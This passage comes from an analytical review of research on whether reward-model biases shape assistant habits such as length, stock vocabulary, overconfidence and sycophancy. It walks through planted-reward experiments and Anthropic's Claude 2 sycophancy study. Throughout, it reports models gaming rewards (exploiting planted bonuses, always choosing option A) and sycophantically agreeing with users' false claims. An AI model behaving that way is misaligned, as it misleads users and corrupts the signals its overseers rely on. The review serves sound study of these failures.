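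He and colleagues then fine-tuned that second reward model on counterexamples, which raised its accuracy on a benchmark of known exploits from 70% to 79%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases. On the benchmark's sycophancy questions, accuracy rose by only about one point, and another reward model got slightly worse.

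These three studies show that a bias exists and that researchers can reduce it. None of them trained a policy against the original or the repaired reward models, so they did not test whether an assistant trained on the repaired scores would behave differently.

### Inference by resemblance

The usual argument is that reward models favour some trait and released assistants overdo it, so the reward models caused the excess. In their 2025 token search, Christian and colleagues found that reward models tend to give common words higher scores, and they cautiously suggest that this "may contribute" to the generic style of public language models.

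People also complain that assistants overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate", which were fairly rare before 2023. A preference for common words can't explain that. But one of the ten reward models scored "sonder" very highly, so someone could also cite the same study to blame reward models for fancy vocabulary. With enough reward models and enough traits, some matches will turn up by chance. The argument becomes much stronger if someone shows that training against the reward model produces the trait, as researchers have done for length.

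### Length

The main study is *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They used three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and artificially generated dialogues (RLCD). For each set, they fitted a reward model and used it to train Llama-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning. The model's answers became longer in all three cases.

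To measure how much of the reward improvement came from length, they sorted answers into narrow length bands and compared scores within each band before and after training. They also repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The win rates below show how often a simulated panel of annotators preferred the trained model to the model it started from.

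| Training data | Average tokens, before and after | Reward gain left within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. A reward that did not depend on content did about as well as a learned one on all three datasets, although the simulated annotators may themselves favour longer answers.

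The researchers then tried to stop answers from growing longer by tripling the drift penalty, subtracting points for length, and dropping very long answers from training. Some of these changes made training fail, and where it worked, answers still ended up longer than at the start. The researchers also changed the reward model's data. Balancing the WebGPT comparisons by length moved the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Much of what the model had learned was apparently to prefer the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models are the main source of the length increase.

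This covers the first three links of the chain but not later training, release checks or harm. The policies were unreleased research models. Rewarding length is also not always an error, since a longer answer may contain more useful information.

The result may not apply to current reward models either. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a short correct answer, a padded correct answer almost three times as long, and a wrong answer of ordinary length. An older reward model scored the padded answer above the short correct one. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove this bias, had overcorrected and sometimes scored the wrong answer above the padded correct one. If an assistant trained against one of these newer models still gives long-winded answers, the 2023 explanation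 doesn't fit it.

### Stock vocabulary

There is less evidence about words like "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) considers the hypothesis that annotators slightly prefer answers with certain words and that training magnifies the preference. Little is publicly known about the annotators AI companies employ, so the researchers recruited 201 people in India as stand-ins.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, took the idea further in two steps. First they compared the base version of Llama 3.2 with the version tuned to act as an assistant. Each version received the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and continued them. The assistant version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words and the base model 0.6 times, a rise of more than 8,000%, although the base model's figure comes from only one or two occurrences.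 The list of words with the largest increases also includes "radar" and "theanine", which suggests some noise. Still, of the 814 words that the assistant version used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also significantly more common in its continuations than in the real abstracts.

Next they tested whether people like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for content and length, one with many of the suspect words and the other with few. They left out "delve" and 20 other notorious words because readers may have learned to dislike them. Of 400 participants, most of them in Africa, a little over half passed the attention checks and other filters. These people chose the version with more suspect words 52.4% of the time.

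The preference is statistically significant but very small. In a Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points. At that gap, ideal training with β = 1 would make a rare trait about 10% more common, and an 80-fold increase would need a β of about 46. The comparison is rough because the gap applies to whole abstracts and the increase to a single word. Bored participants may also have made a stronger preference look weaker. Even so, it isn't obvious that such a small preference could produce the whole change, and some words may have spread for other reasons.

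Juzek and Ward showed that a group of stand-in annotators slightly prefers the words and that the finished assistant uses them more, but they did not examine a reward model or train a policy. The two versions of Llama they compared also differ in instruction tuning and safety training. They assume these had no effect on vocabulary because they know of no work showing such an effect. Comparing the model immediately before and after preference training would have made this assumption unnecessary.

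The words may not have come from a reward model's error. Llama 3's preference training involves direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy to fit the preference comparisons without a separate reward model. If the words came from that step, the fault was in the comparisons.

### Overconfidence

Assistants often state wrong answers without any sign of doubt. A reward model that encouraged honesty about uncertainty would rank four kinds of answer in this order:

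correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

Fein and colleagues checked this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. All five reward models got the last part of the order wrong, scoring wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models more likely to score a wrong one higher, cutting their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

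The researchers also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer, adapting an earlier test by Leng and colleagues. Ideally a reward model would favour "high" on questions it can judge correctly and "low" on those it can't. The correlation between the label it favoured and its own accuracy ranged from about zero to 0.35.

Much of this bias was easy to remove. Fein and colleagues measured the average difference in a reward model's internal activity between hedged and direct answers, then subtracted that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty for hedging and had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. The same kind of fix failed for sycophancy. On questions they could otherwise answer, the five reward models sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time, and the fix also made them less likely to agree with users who were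 right.

The overconfidence tests cover only the reward models. Fein and colleagues say they did not examine what policies learn from these models, so it remains an open question whether policies become overconfident this way. If a policy almost never hedges before this training, there are few hedged answers to discourage, and its overconfidence must have come from an earlier stage. The test phrase is also a crude hedge. A good answer would specify which step is doubtful and why, and a reward model might score that quite differently.

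### Private reward models and the direction of cause

The reward models behind commercial assistants are private, so outsiders have to match a habit of one company's assistant to an error in someone else's reward model. Public reward models differ in which words they score highest and even in whether they reward or penalize padding, so any one of them is a doubtful substitute for a private model. OpenAI could check its own reward signals when it investigated the goblin vocabulary, which no outside researcher could have done.

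Publishing the reward models would help, but an assistant's habit could still have caused the matching error in a reward model, rather than the reverse. Language models wrote many of the answers in the comparisons used to train reward models. Suppose the best assistants of 2024 happened to use bulleted lists often. Annotators would often choose their answers because they were more accurate, and a reward model trained on those choices could learn that lists are a sign of quality.

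Fein and colleagues found signs of something similar. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of one language model's writing compared with that of nine others, and correlated this with the scores that reward models gave the answers. Every reward model they tested favoured or penalized the styles of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles. The researchers suggest the reward models picked up the styles of the language models that wrote their training data, though they did not trace this to particular comparisons in that data.

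A reward model and an assistant may also share a tendency because developers often build both from the same pretrained model. The 2026 study by Christian and colleagues shows that a reward model can keep the pretrained model's leanings through tens of thousands of comparisons. An assistant built on Gemma might talk a lot about love, and a Gemma-based reward model might score such talk highly, without either having influenced the other. The length-only experiment by Singhal and colleagues avoids this problem because they wrote the reward themselves, so its preference could not have come from the policy or from a shared pretrained model.

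## Experiments that plant a known error and follow it

Singhal and colleagues rewarded some of their policies only for length, so they knew why those policies wrote longer answers. Other researchers have since used the same approach with stranger preferences. They build a known error into the reward, train a policy on it and count how often the favoured behaviour appears, usually comparing the result with a run without the error.

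### How much of a planted preference gets through

Some AI companies promise not to train on documents that customers upload, but customers have no good way to check. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) proposes a test. An auditor uploads documents containing a marker, asks questions about them, and approves of the answers more often when they include a meaningless string such as ZXYPRKLMQST. If the company trains on these conversations and the documents in them, its assistant should become slightly more likely to write the string when the marker appears.

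The researchers tried this on two small open models of about 2 billion parameters, with the marker in 1% of the examples. A simulated user approved of decent answers 60% of the time and poor ones 40% of the time. When a document contained the marker, writing the string raised the chance of approval by up to ten percentage points, and leaving it out lowered the chance. They fitted a reward model to this feedback and trained a policy against it, both for answering questions and for summarizing meetings. For each task, they trained 50 policies with the documents included and 50 without.

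The reward model learned the preference well. Its score for an answer containing the string was 0.48 points higher when the document had the marker, and 0.53 points higher in the summarizing task. If the scores are read as log-odds of approval, this is about the size of the planted preference, since going from 60% to 70% approval adds 0.44. In the trained policies, however, the marker raised the log-probability of the string by only about 0.08 and 0.12 in the two tasks. Chen and colleagues divided these increases by the reward differences, got 17% and 23%, and concluded that reinforcement learning "attenuates reward-model biases rather than amplifying them".

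The 17% ratio is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' result that a positive reward gap makes a trait more common. The ratio divides a change in log-probability by a difference in reward score. Under their formula for ideal training, a constant reward gap changes a trait's log-odds by β times the gap, so the ratio is roughly β. A ratio of 17% means that this training run had about the same effect as ideal training at β = 0.17. With the same reward model and β = 3, the ratio would be 300%, and judging amplification by the ratio would lead to the conclusion that reinforcement learning amplifies bias. Expressed as probabilities, the marker made the string about 8% more likely in one task and 13% more likely in the other. These increases are small, but they count as amplification in Shapira and colleagues' sense, which is an increase from a base rate.

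The match with the formula is only approximate. The formula applies to whole answers and compares the policy before and after training, whereas Chen and colleagues measured the string at a fixed point in the answer and compared two versions of a document.

They attribute the small effect to the drift penalty, but that seems unlikely given their settings. The penalty weights were 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the algorithm. Even the larger weight corresponds to β = 25, at which ideal training would have made a rare string over 100,000 times as likely. Short training is probably a better explanation. The policy saw each prompt once, and only one prompt in a hundred had the marker, so it had few chances to be rewarded for writing the string.

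The effect was also weaker when the marker appeared in only 0.5% of the feedback examples, and it nearly vanished at 0.1%. It varied among policies trained in the same way, too. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the clean question-answering policies, the test caught 67% of those trained on tainted feedback. Ordinary measures of answer quality would not have revealed the planted preference, because they were almost identical with and without it.

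The researchers added an instruction to the question telling the model to write the string if it saw the marker, so that training would have enough such answers to reinforce. The experiment therefore shows what optimization does with a favoured behaviour that the policy already produces, but not whether a policy would start producing the behaviour without such help.

### Errors that training never found

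Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy find the error by itself. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to follow detailed instructions and to answer health questions. One AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a checklist. Another checked only for a planted feature and added 0.5 if it was there. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see the total rise while the checklist score stayed flat or fell.

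The researchers planted one of four preferences in each run: for certain words or stock phrases (such as "feel free"), a polite or blessing tone, a rigid layout, or self-praise in the answers. They tested each preference on two tasks, for eight runs in total. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the gap between the total and checklist scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the preferred feature had passed set thresholds.

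| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio early in training | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Stock phrases | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Stock words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Tone | Instructions | not given | never |
| Layout | Health | not given | never |

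The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in answers that do the task well and in answers that do it badly. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Exploitation generally began later where the ratio was lower, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature sooner if it is already associated with success. The covariance result is consistent with this. Reinforcement depends on the feature's total advantage, which is the bonus of 0.5 plus or minus whatever answers with the feature gain or lose on the checklist. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, which offset part of its bonus. However, six runs are not many for establishing a pattern like this.

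Features usually spread fast once the policy had found them. On the health questions, stock phrases went from 20% to 60% of high-scoring answers in 18 steps. Only the rigid layout spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. It may have been harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

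In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues think the features were too rare in those tasks, since few people end a reply to a formatting instruction with a blessing, and a rigid template suits few complicated medical questions. They expect that the policy would have found both features with much longer training. This fits the theory, in which an answer with almost no starting probability gains almost nothing, but it is a hypothesis. They neither reported how often the two features appeared at the start nor extended the runs. The template might also have lowered the checklist score enough to cancel much of the bonus. One test would be to fine-tune the policy to produce occasional blessings and see whether it then begins to exploit the bonus.

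A larger error makes exploitation start earlier, though by less than one might expect. With the bonus raised from 0.3 to 1.0, exploitation of stock phrases in the health task began at step 70 instead of 133, and exploitation of the layout in the instruction task began at step 262 instead of 316.

An auditor who examined the reward in either of the two unexploited runs would have found a serious error, a bonus worth half the checklist's scale for something unrelated to quality. If the auditor had predicted that the trained model would exploit the error, they would have been wrong, at least for the length of those runs. It can also be wrong to infer that a reward is sound because the trained model lacks a bad habit, since the same reward might teach that habit to a different starting policy.

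The runs also included a version without any planted preference as a control. On a health benchmark, ordinary training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On an instruction-following benchmark, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bonus and fell to 23.7 with it. But on a general chat benchmark, where an AI judge compares answers, the instruction-following model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge shares some of the planted preferences. If so, a developer who relied on this kind of benchmark before release could have chosen the worse model.

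### Grading criteria that reward agreement

Telling users to feel free to ask more questions does little harm. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied a more worrying possibility, that a developer who asks an AI judge to reward a pleasant trait, such as supportiveness, gets agreement with false claims as a side effect.

The researchers chose 20 values and had a language model write grading criteria for each. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria came close to requiring it. The criteria for supportiveness penalize answers that "challenge the user's position", and those for social harmony reward avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a paired set of criteria that favoured the opposite, such as honest criticism instead of support.

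The researchers then trained the small Llama 3.2 3B model once with each of the 40 sets of criteria and once with a neutral judge. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Every trained model answered more than 3,000 test messages containing claims whose validity the researchers had already labelled. A separate AI grader counted the answers that endorsed or did not correct a claim that needed correction.

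| Training step | Excess of inappropriate agreement under the value's criteria over the opposite criteria |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 percentage points |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

By the end of training, the difference was positive for all 20 values, and largest for supportiveness at about 6 points. The difference was still growing, and the batch sizes imply that the models had seen only about half of the 30,823 available prompts, so it would not have stayed at 2.95 points with further training.

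The figure compares two opposite kinds of criteria, but a comparison with the neutral judge is more useful for estimating harm. The average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% with the value's criteria, 37.9% with the neutral judge and 36.9% with the opposite criteria. Rewarding these values therefore raised the rate by about 2 points. The other 38 points or so must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the original model or the neutral judge's own biases.

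The way the values were chosen also limits the result. A language model first rated 3,602 candidate values for their risk of encouraging sycophancy. The researchers kept 200 that combined high risk with frequent use in real conversations. For each of these, they asked the model to predict which of two answers a judge devoted to that value would choose in each of 20 test conversations. They took the final 20 values from those for which the model predicted the sycophantic answer at least 17 times. When they repeated the training with 20 values picked at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others. "Clinical precision", for example, reduced inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore claim only to have demonstrated a mechanism, and say that the size of the effect does not show how common or severe accidental sycophancy is in deployed systems.

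There was also only one training run per set of criteria, so the error bars reflect the choice of test messages but not random variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain the overall difference, which was consistent across 20 pairs, but the ranking of individual values could easily change if training were repeated.

An AI judge can also make errors that nobody planted. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three much stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. All three rejected 39% of these new successes at first and 65% later in training. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better judge, the figure for the 7-billion-parameter model stayed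 between 15% and 21%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as their training judge, which suggests that the effect they found came mainly from the criteria rather than from a judge that misread them. An accurate judge does not protect against bad criteria. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that in the medical runs with the stronger judge, AI judges working without a checklist preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts.

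### Habits that the reward did not favour

Training can spread a habit even when the reward model does not favor that habit. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an example in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion parameters so that, for certain prompts, its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. Then they ran best-of-N selection with four public reward models that had no part in the fine-tuning.

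All four of these reward models usually scored an answer containing "AI" lower than one with similar content that didn't contain it. Yet the word became more common as N grew, because the reward models gave higher scores to better answers, and those happened to contain the word. In a separate test, the researchers made answers with and without the word about equally good, and selection no longer made it more common.

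In the lemon-delivery example, suppose that the assistant's careful answers, which work out the loss on each delivery, usually open with a compliment, while its careless answers don't. A reward model might slightly lower an answer's score for a compliment and still score the careful answers much higher. Training would then produce more compliments. But adding a compliment to an otherwise unchanged answer would lower its score slightly, which would wrongly suggest that training makes compliments less common. To predict the effect of training, an auditor has to score the policy's own answers, in which compliments and careful arithmetic usually appear together.

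Hahm and colleagues created this correlation on purpose and say it is an open question whether ordinary training also produces it. That seems plausible, since language models pick up many habits together from the same sources.

A similar problem can arise even when every score is correct. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. The reward always scored the chosen option correctly, but a model could earn full marks either by doing the mathematics or by always choosing A.

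Many small models learned to choose A. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B picked A on 94% of test questions with shuffled answers, up from 26%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Some models calculated the right number but still chose A. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B is larger than one of the Qwen models that kept solving them.

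Fixing one error can also bring out another. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models penalize hedging, but they did not train a policy to see if it became overconfident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) added a penalty for long answers to an otherwise standard training run. Answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The penalty may have led the policy to drop hedges because they make answers longer.

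One case involves preferences that played no part in the policy's reward training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated an experiment that Marks and colleagues published earlier that year. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on artificial documents describing about 50 supposed biases of reward models, such as biases toward film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places or chocolate in recipes. They then used direct preference optimization to reward the model for acting on 46 of these, and removed every example in which any of five others came up.

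The model had been trained on text that described these biases in reward models, and rewarding it for acting on some of them led it to act on the five held-out ones as well. When the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring answers, the behavior did not spread to the held-out biases.

This result makes it harder to trace a habit to its source. Preference training brought out the five held-out behaviours, but an investigator would find no score in that training that favoured any of them. The set-up is artificial, because the documents told the model exactly which behaviours reward models supposedly score highly. Real pretraining text contains plenty of discussion of reward models giving high scores to long or flattering answers, but it is unknown whether an ordinary assistant would draw on it in the same way.

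### From small runs to a released assistant

Planted errors can reach a policy, but the share of answers they affect ranges from none to almost all. Most of these experiments measure only that effect, but the multiple-choice study also tested whether a habit survives more training. Mishra and colleagues took the models that had learned to pick A and trained them for 200 more steps on questions with shuffled answers. Some returned to nearly normal, but others did not, and the habit was especially persistent outside mathematics. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and formal logic, two of the three runs of one small Qwen model still chose A about 84% of the time. A developer who tested only the subject used in the corrective training could miss this.

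Better monitoring during training might catch some errors sooner. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the prompts, answers and total scores from their six exploited runs, without telling it what they had planted. It detected exploitation in all six and identified fairly accurately when it began, for about five cents per run. A simpler monitor, which looked at a few answers from each of 16 points in training without comparing them, missed it in three. The researchers tested the agent only on runs where something had gone wrong, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

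The experiments with planted scores or criteria used policies of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and most training runs lasted a thousand steps or fewer. Commercial assistants are far larger, and their developers combine several reward signals. Larger models won't necessarily be safer. Some resisted the option-A shortcut, but the 70-billion-parameter model picked up preferences from text that only described them.

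No company offered any of these trained models to the public as an assistant. Sheshadri and colleagues published theirs for anyone to download, but as practice material for people who audit AI systems. The experiments therefore involved no ordinary users and provide no evidence about harm to them. They also can't show how much of a particular assistant's behaviour comes from its reward model. To find that out, someone would have to run the same kind of test with the reward model used to train that assistant, which usually only its developer can do.

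## A developer tests the reward model behind its own assistant

Anthropic came close to such a test with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the reward model used to train Claude 2, the company's assistant at the time. They could study the reward model's scores, some of the human comparisons it was trained on, and the reinforcement learning run that used it. The reward model's training data combined people's judgments of which answers were more helpful with an AI's judgments of which were more harmless.

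The study's evidence that human feedback makes assistants sycophantic is mixed. People still cite it in support of that claim, even though Claude 2 is long obsolete.

### Sycophancy in released assistants

The researchers began with five assistants: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. Three of their tests come up again later in the study:

- **Feedback.** The user asks for comments on a text and says whether they like it. The score is how much more often the comments turn positive when the user likes the text than when they dislike it.
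- **Answer.** The user asks a factual question and tentatively suggests or rejects an answer. The score is the change in the assistant's accuracy.
- **Mimicry.** The user credits a famous poem to the wrong poet and asks for an analysis. The score is how often the assistant repeats the wrong name without giving the right one, counting only poems it can identify when asked.

All five assistants showed some sycophancy. Claude 2 praised an argument about the colour of the sun when the user liked it and found a "flawed premise" in the same argument when the user didn't. A wrong suggestion from the user cut Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. In another test, the user asked the assistant if it was sure of its answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 on 42%.

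Sharma and colleagues thought training might explain this consistency, since all five assistants had learned from human feedback. But all five had also learned from huge amounts of human text, and the comparison included no assistant trained without human feedback, so it can't show which stage of training was responsible.

### The annotators' comparisons

The next step was to find out what the human annotators had rewarded. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset that had also helped train the Claude 2 reward model. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature φ was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were about equal. A statistical model then estimated a weight α for each feature:

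log-odds that the annotator preferred A = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

A Bradley-Terry model whose score combines 23 named features predicted 71.3% of the annotators' choices in comparisons that weren't used to train it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, predicted about 72%, so the features captured most of what a large network could predict.

With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24 points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Being truthful also improved an answer's chance of winning.

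Matching beliefs may have ranked higher because it combines two features, agreement with views the user stated and agreement with views the user implied, whose effects the researchers could not reliably separate. GPT-4 also judged agreement with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs" without checking whether the beliefs were true. The feature can therefore include agreement that isn't sycophantic, such as giving a recipe without meat to someone who mentions being a vegetarian. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later accounted for whether the user's claim was valid and found that annotators' preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

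### True and false answers to misconceptions

The static test of the reward model used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, the user stated the misconception as their own view and asked for a comment. The researchers sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true.

They then compared the reward model's scores for three kinds of answer. Brief true answers were stock sentences such as "I don't think that's right." Explained true answers were paragraphs refuting the misconception, and sycophantic answers were paragraphs arguing for it.

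The reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the brief true one 95% of the time. It usually scored the true answer with an explanation above the sycophantic one, but on the hardest level it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure comes from comparing a persuasive paragraph with a single sentence that gives no reasons. A reward model that simply scored detailed responses higher would produce much the same result. Comparing the brief correction with a brief "Yes, that's right" would have been a fairer test.

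The 45% figure is more informative because both answers contain an explanation. But it is not an estimate of how often the reward model made this error in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately made the test hard to see how the model would score answers from a very capable sycophant. They generated the sycophantic answers with a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. They instructed it to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 attempts for each misconception and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the true answers.

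The hardest level also has only 33 misconceptions, so 45% is about 15 of them. One of the misconceptions is that the Weight Watchers diet programme is "sensible and long-standing", which is at least partly a matter of opinion. Sharma and colleagues call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that some of its statements may be true.

Human judges had similar trouble. Five crowd workers compared each true answer that came with an explanation to the sycophantic one, without looking anything up. They tended to prefer the true answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes, because they were reading replies to someone else's belief. More likely, the false paragraphs convinced some of them.

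The reward model, too, may have given a high score to a well-written argument for a falsehood, regardless of what the user believed. Scoring the same paragraphs after a neutral question would help distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for persuasive writing. The two problems also need different remedies, because annotators who are fooled need time and sources, while annotators who like agreement need different instructions.

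### Selection and training

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether optimizing against the reward model made answers more sycophantic. For best-of-N sampling, they drew 32 answers to each test prompt from the helpful-only Claude 1.3 and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best from up to 32 of them. For reinforcement learning, they measured sycophancy at different points in the run that produced Claude 2. They did the same for an older Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters and a different reward model.

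| Test | Best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | rose | rose | rose |
| Answer | fell | no increase reported | rose |
| Mimicry | fell | rose | no clear trend |

Mimicry fell in one case, rose in another and showed no clear trend in the third. The first two cases used the same reward model, so the reward model alone can't explain why mimicry fell in one and rose in the other.

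The difference could have several causes. The two methods started from different policies, and how a trait changes depends on which answers the starting policy gives. They also used different prompts. Best-of-N applied the reward model directly to the test questions about poems, whereas reinforcement learning optimized answers to Anthropic's general mix of prompts and affected answers about poems only as a by-product. The policy might, for example, have learned to write fluent, confident analysis that leaves less room for correcting the user. Best-of-32 is also fairly mild selection compared with a full training run. The researchers did not test these explanations and left the question to later work.

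Feedback sycophancy is the only kind that rose in all three cases. It is also the closest to ordinary flattery, and texts such as poems have no correct answer for annotators to check. The increase is the best evidence in the study that optimizing against Anthropic's reward models made a sycophantic habit more common. But this was not an ablation, because Anthropic did not repeat the Claude 2 run with a different reward model. The original reward model also reflected AI judgements about harmlessness, so the increase can't be attributed to human judgements alone.

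Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, from which Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They add that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out, which did not happen. That is reasonable, but the persistence of sycophancy is weak evidence about what the reward model favoured. The reward model might have scored sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses about equally, or the training prompts might have featured users' mistakes too little for a penalty to have much effect.

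### More sycophantic than what?

To judge the reward model's influence, the researchers needed something to compare it with. Besides the unoptimized answers, they used two alternatives.

One was the same reward model with an extra exchange placed before the conversation. In that exchange, the user asks for an accurate answer that ignores their own opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees. A reward model scores an answer based on the whole conversation, so the added text changes the scores without any retraining. The researchers call this version "non-sycophantic", although it reduced sycophancy without eliminating it. In the three tests above, best-of-N with the ordinary reward model consistently gave more sycophantic answers than best-of-N with this version.

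This comparison is a proper experiment because only the scoring changed between two runs on the same candidate answers. It shows that the reward model could favour more truthful answers than it did by default. A person who asks for an analysis of a poem presumably wants the answer to name the right poet, so the default scores were probably inappropriate even for users who had not asked for honesty.

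The other alternative was an oracle, an imaginary reward model that always picks a truthful answer if there is one. Sharma and colleagues used it in a second experiment on the misconceptions. They again told the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to deceive, drew 4,096 answers for each misconception, and had Claude 2 check which ones refuted the false claim. On the hardest level, the ordinary reward model chose a sycophantic answer for about 75% of misconceptions, compared with about 25% for the oracle.

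The oracle fails only when none of the 4,096 answers refutes the misconception, so its 25% failure rate comes from the policy and no selection method could have lowered it. For the other 75% of misconceptions, at least one truthful answer was available, but the ordinary reward model picked one only about a third of the time, or for 25% of all misconceptions.

The oracle is a demanding standard. It needs only one truthful answer among 4,096, however clumsy, and the answers came from a model instructed to deceive. A developer would not want a reward model to choose the only truthful answer if it were unreadable. Still, the gap is large, and the "non-sycophantic" version also did better than the ordinary one on average across all the misconceptions.

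Yet best-of-N with the ordinary reward model produced answers that were less sycophantic, on average across the misconceptions, than the starting policy's answers without selection. They were still more sycophantic than answers selected with a better reward model.

Suppose an assistant praises the lemon-delivery plan in 60% of its answers before training and in 50% afterwards, and that training with a more truthful reward model would have lowered the figure to 20%. Whether the reward model caused the praise depends on the comparison. Training with it reduced praise by 10 percentage points from the starting policy, but left it 30 points higher than training with the better reward model would have. People who disagree about whether reward models "cause" sycophancy may be making different comparisons.

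Shapira and colleagues compare the trained policy with the one before training, which is the right baseline for testing whether optimization amplified a habit, the third link in the chain. By that comparison, optimizing against Claude 2's reward model increased feedback sycophancy under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, increased mimicry only under reinforcement learning, and reduced answer sycophancy under best-of-N.

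The realistic baseline for judging what the developer should have done is the same assistant trained with a better reward model, not the starting policy, which nobody was going to release. The oracle can't be that better reward model because nobody can build one. Anthropic could have used the truth-prompted reward model, but the study tested it only with best-of-N. A full training run against it would have come closest to showing how much of Claude 2's sycophancy was avoidable.

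### Did the study prove that human feedback causes sycophancy?

Sharma and colleagues wrote that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses". Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), the web page announcing the study, has the same wording. The paper's conclusion says slightly more firmly, without "likely", that these preferences play a role, but it also says that several factors drive sycophancy.

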